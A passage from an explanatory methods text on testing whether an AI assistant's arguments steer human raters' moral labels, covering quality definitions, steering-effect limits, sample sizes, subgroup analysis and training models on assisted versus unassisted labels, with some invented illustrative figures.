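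The plan has to define quality first, because the definition determines the primary measure. If the labels should record public opinion, the primary measure is their distance from an unassisted survey, and a philosophers' panel is irrelevant. If they should reflect raters' considered judgments, the primary measure is the share of labels that raters keep after hearing both sides with full information and enough time. If the aim is to get closer to moral truth, a blind panel's judgment is probably the best available substitute for it. The plan also has to specify how to count posts on which the panel can't decide. When Baltay and colleagues counted all the ambiguous X-rays as healthy instead of leaving them out, the estimated benefit of assistance almost disappeared.

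The largest tolerable steering effect depends on how the project will use the labels. For an opinion survey, even 5 points could matter more than sampling error. A project that only flags posts for human review can tolerate more. Researchers should set a separate limit for contested posts, because an average over all posts can hide a large effect on the few where raters are unsure. To show that the assistance meets the limit, the whole confidence interval for the steering effect should lie below it. A statistically nonsignificant effect is not enough, because a small study can miss a large effect.

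This requirement largely determines the sample size. If the true steering effect is 5 points and the limit is 10, the researchers need about 1,600 independent labels for each side to have an 80% chance of showing that the assistance passes. The panel comparison needs more posts than the invented study had. If the panel truly prefers assisted labels by 50 to 30, researchers with 80 disputed posts will find a significant difference only about 60% of the time. To raise that chance to 80%, they need about 123 disputed posts, or roughly 615 posts in total if the two groups disagree on one in five.

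Subgroup results need even more data. The difference between two halves of a sample has twice the margin of error of the overall result, so detecting a difference as large as the overall effect takes four times as many raters. Subgroup findings can also change with the reference standard. Baltay and colleagues found that more extraverted students were less accurate when scored against the collection's labels, but the association changed direction and was no longer significant when they were scored against the panel's verdicts. The researchers draw no conclusion about personality and recommend choosing the trait, the expected direction and the reference standard in advance. Raters' attitude to AI is a sensible trait to specify, since *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that these attitudes predicted success in working with AI suggestions better than demographic factors did.

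### Training a model on the labels

Developers often train models on labels, so they could train one model on the assisted labels and an identical one on the unassisted labels, then see which performs better. This tests predictive validity, which is whether labels predict the related things they should. Harvey and colleagues found that some annotation researchers consider labels valid if they can train an accurate model on them. But the prediction task can be a poor match for the concept being labelled. In one project that Harvey and colleagues cite, people labelled the emotions on faces at particular moments in a video, and practitioners judged the labels by whether a model could predict broader outcomes, such as whether a person was generally sad.

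Researchers often hold back some of the labels and test how well a trained model predicts them. This is the easiest task to choose but also the most misleading, because labels can be easy to predict without being good. If raters blamed the poster in every post longer than 200 words, a model could learn to predict their labels perfectly. Copied labels are also easy to predict, because an AI's verdicts follow patterns that another AI can learn. In the copying model with 60% copying, a trained model that only imitated the assistant would match 83% of assisted labels and 58% of unassisted ones. The same problem inflated the scores when Schroeder and colleagues tested GPT-4 on labels it had influenced.

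It is better to test both models on both kinds of label and on a panel's verdicts, using posts neither model has seen. The figures below are invented.

| Model trained on | Matches new unassisted labels | Matches new assisted labels | Matches panel verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted labels | 66% | 68% | 70% |
| Assisted labels | 64% | 79% | 70% |

Researchers who tested each model only on its own kind of label would see an improvement from 66% to 79%. The other columns suggest that the assisted labels mainly taught the model to predict assisted labels. A higher score in the last column would be better evidence, but it would still depend on the panel, and the model might share the panel's mistakes. A tie does not prove that the labels are equally good, because random mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of training examples, so assistance could make individual labels more careful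 without making the trained model noticeably better.

Training is more useful for testing whether the assistant's influence carries over into the next model. *Bias in the Loop* raises the concern that later models learn flawed suggestions that raters accepted. Researchers can train one model on labels from raters who read arguments for "permissible" and another on labels from raters who read arguments against it, then compare the models' verdicts on new posts. Taking a majority vote before training can magnify the difference. Suppose that 62.5% of raters choose "permissible" after reading arguments for it and 37.5% after reading arguments against it, a steering effect of 25 points. If five raters who read the same side label the post independently, the majority will choose "permissible" about 72% of the time after arguments for it and 28% after arguments against it, a gap of about 45 points.

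Researchers can also train a model to guess from the label alone which side the assistant took. Because they assigned the sides at random, the model should be right half the time if the assistant has no effect on the labels. With a 25-point steering effect, it can be right 62.5% of the time.
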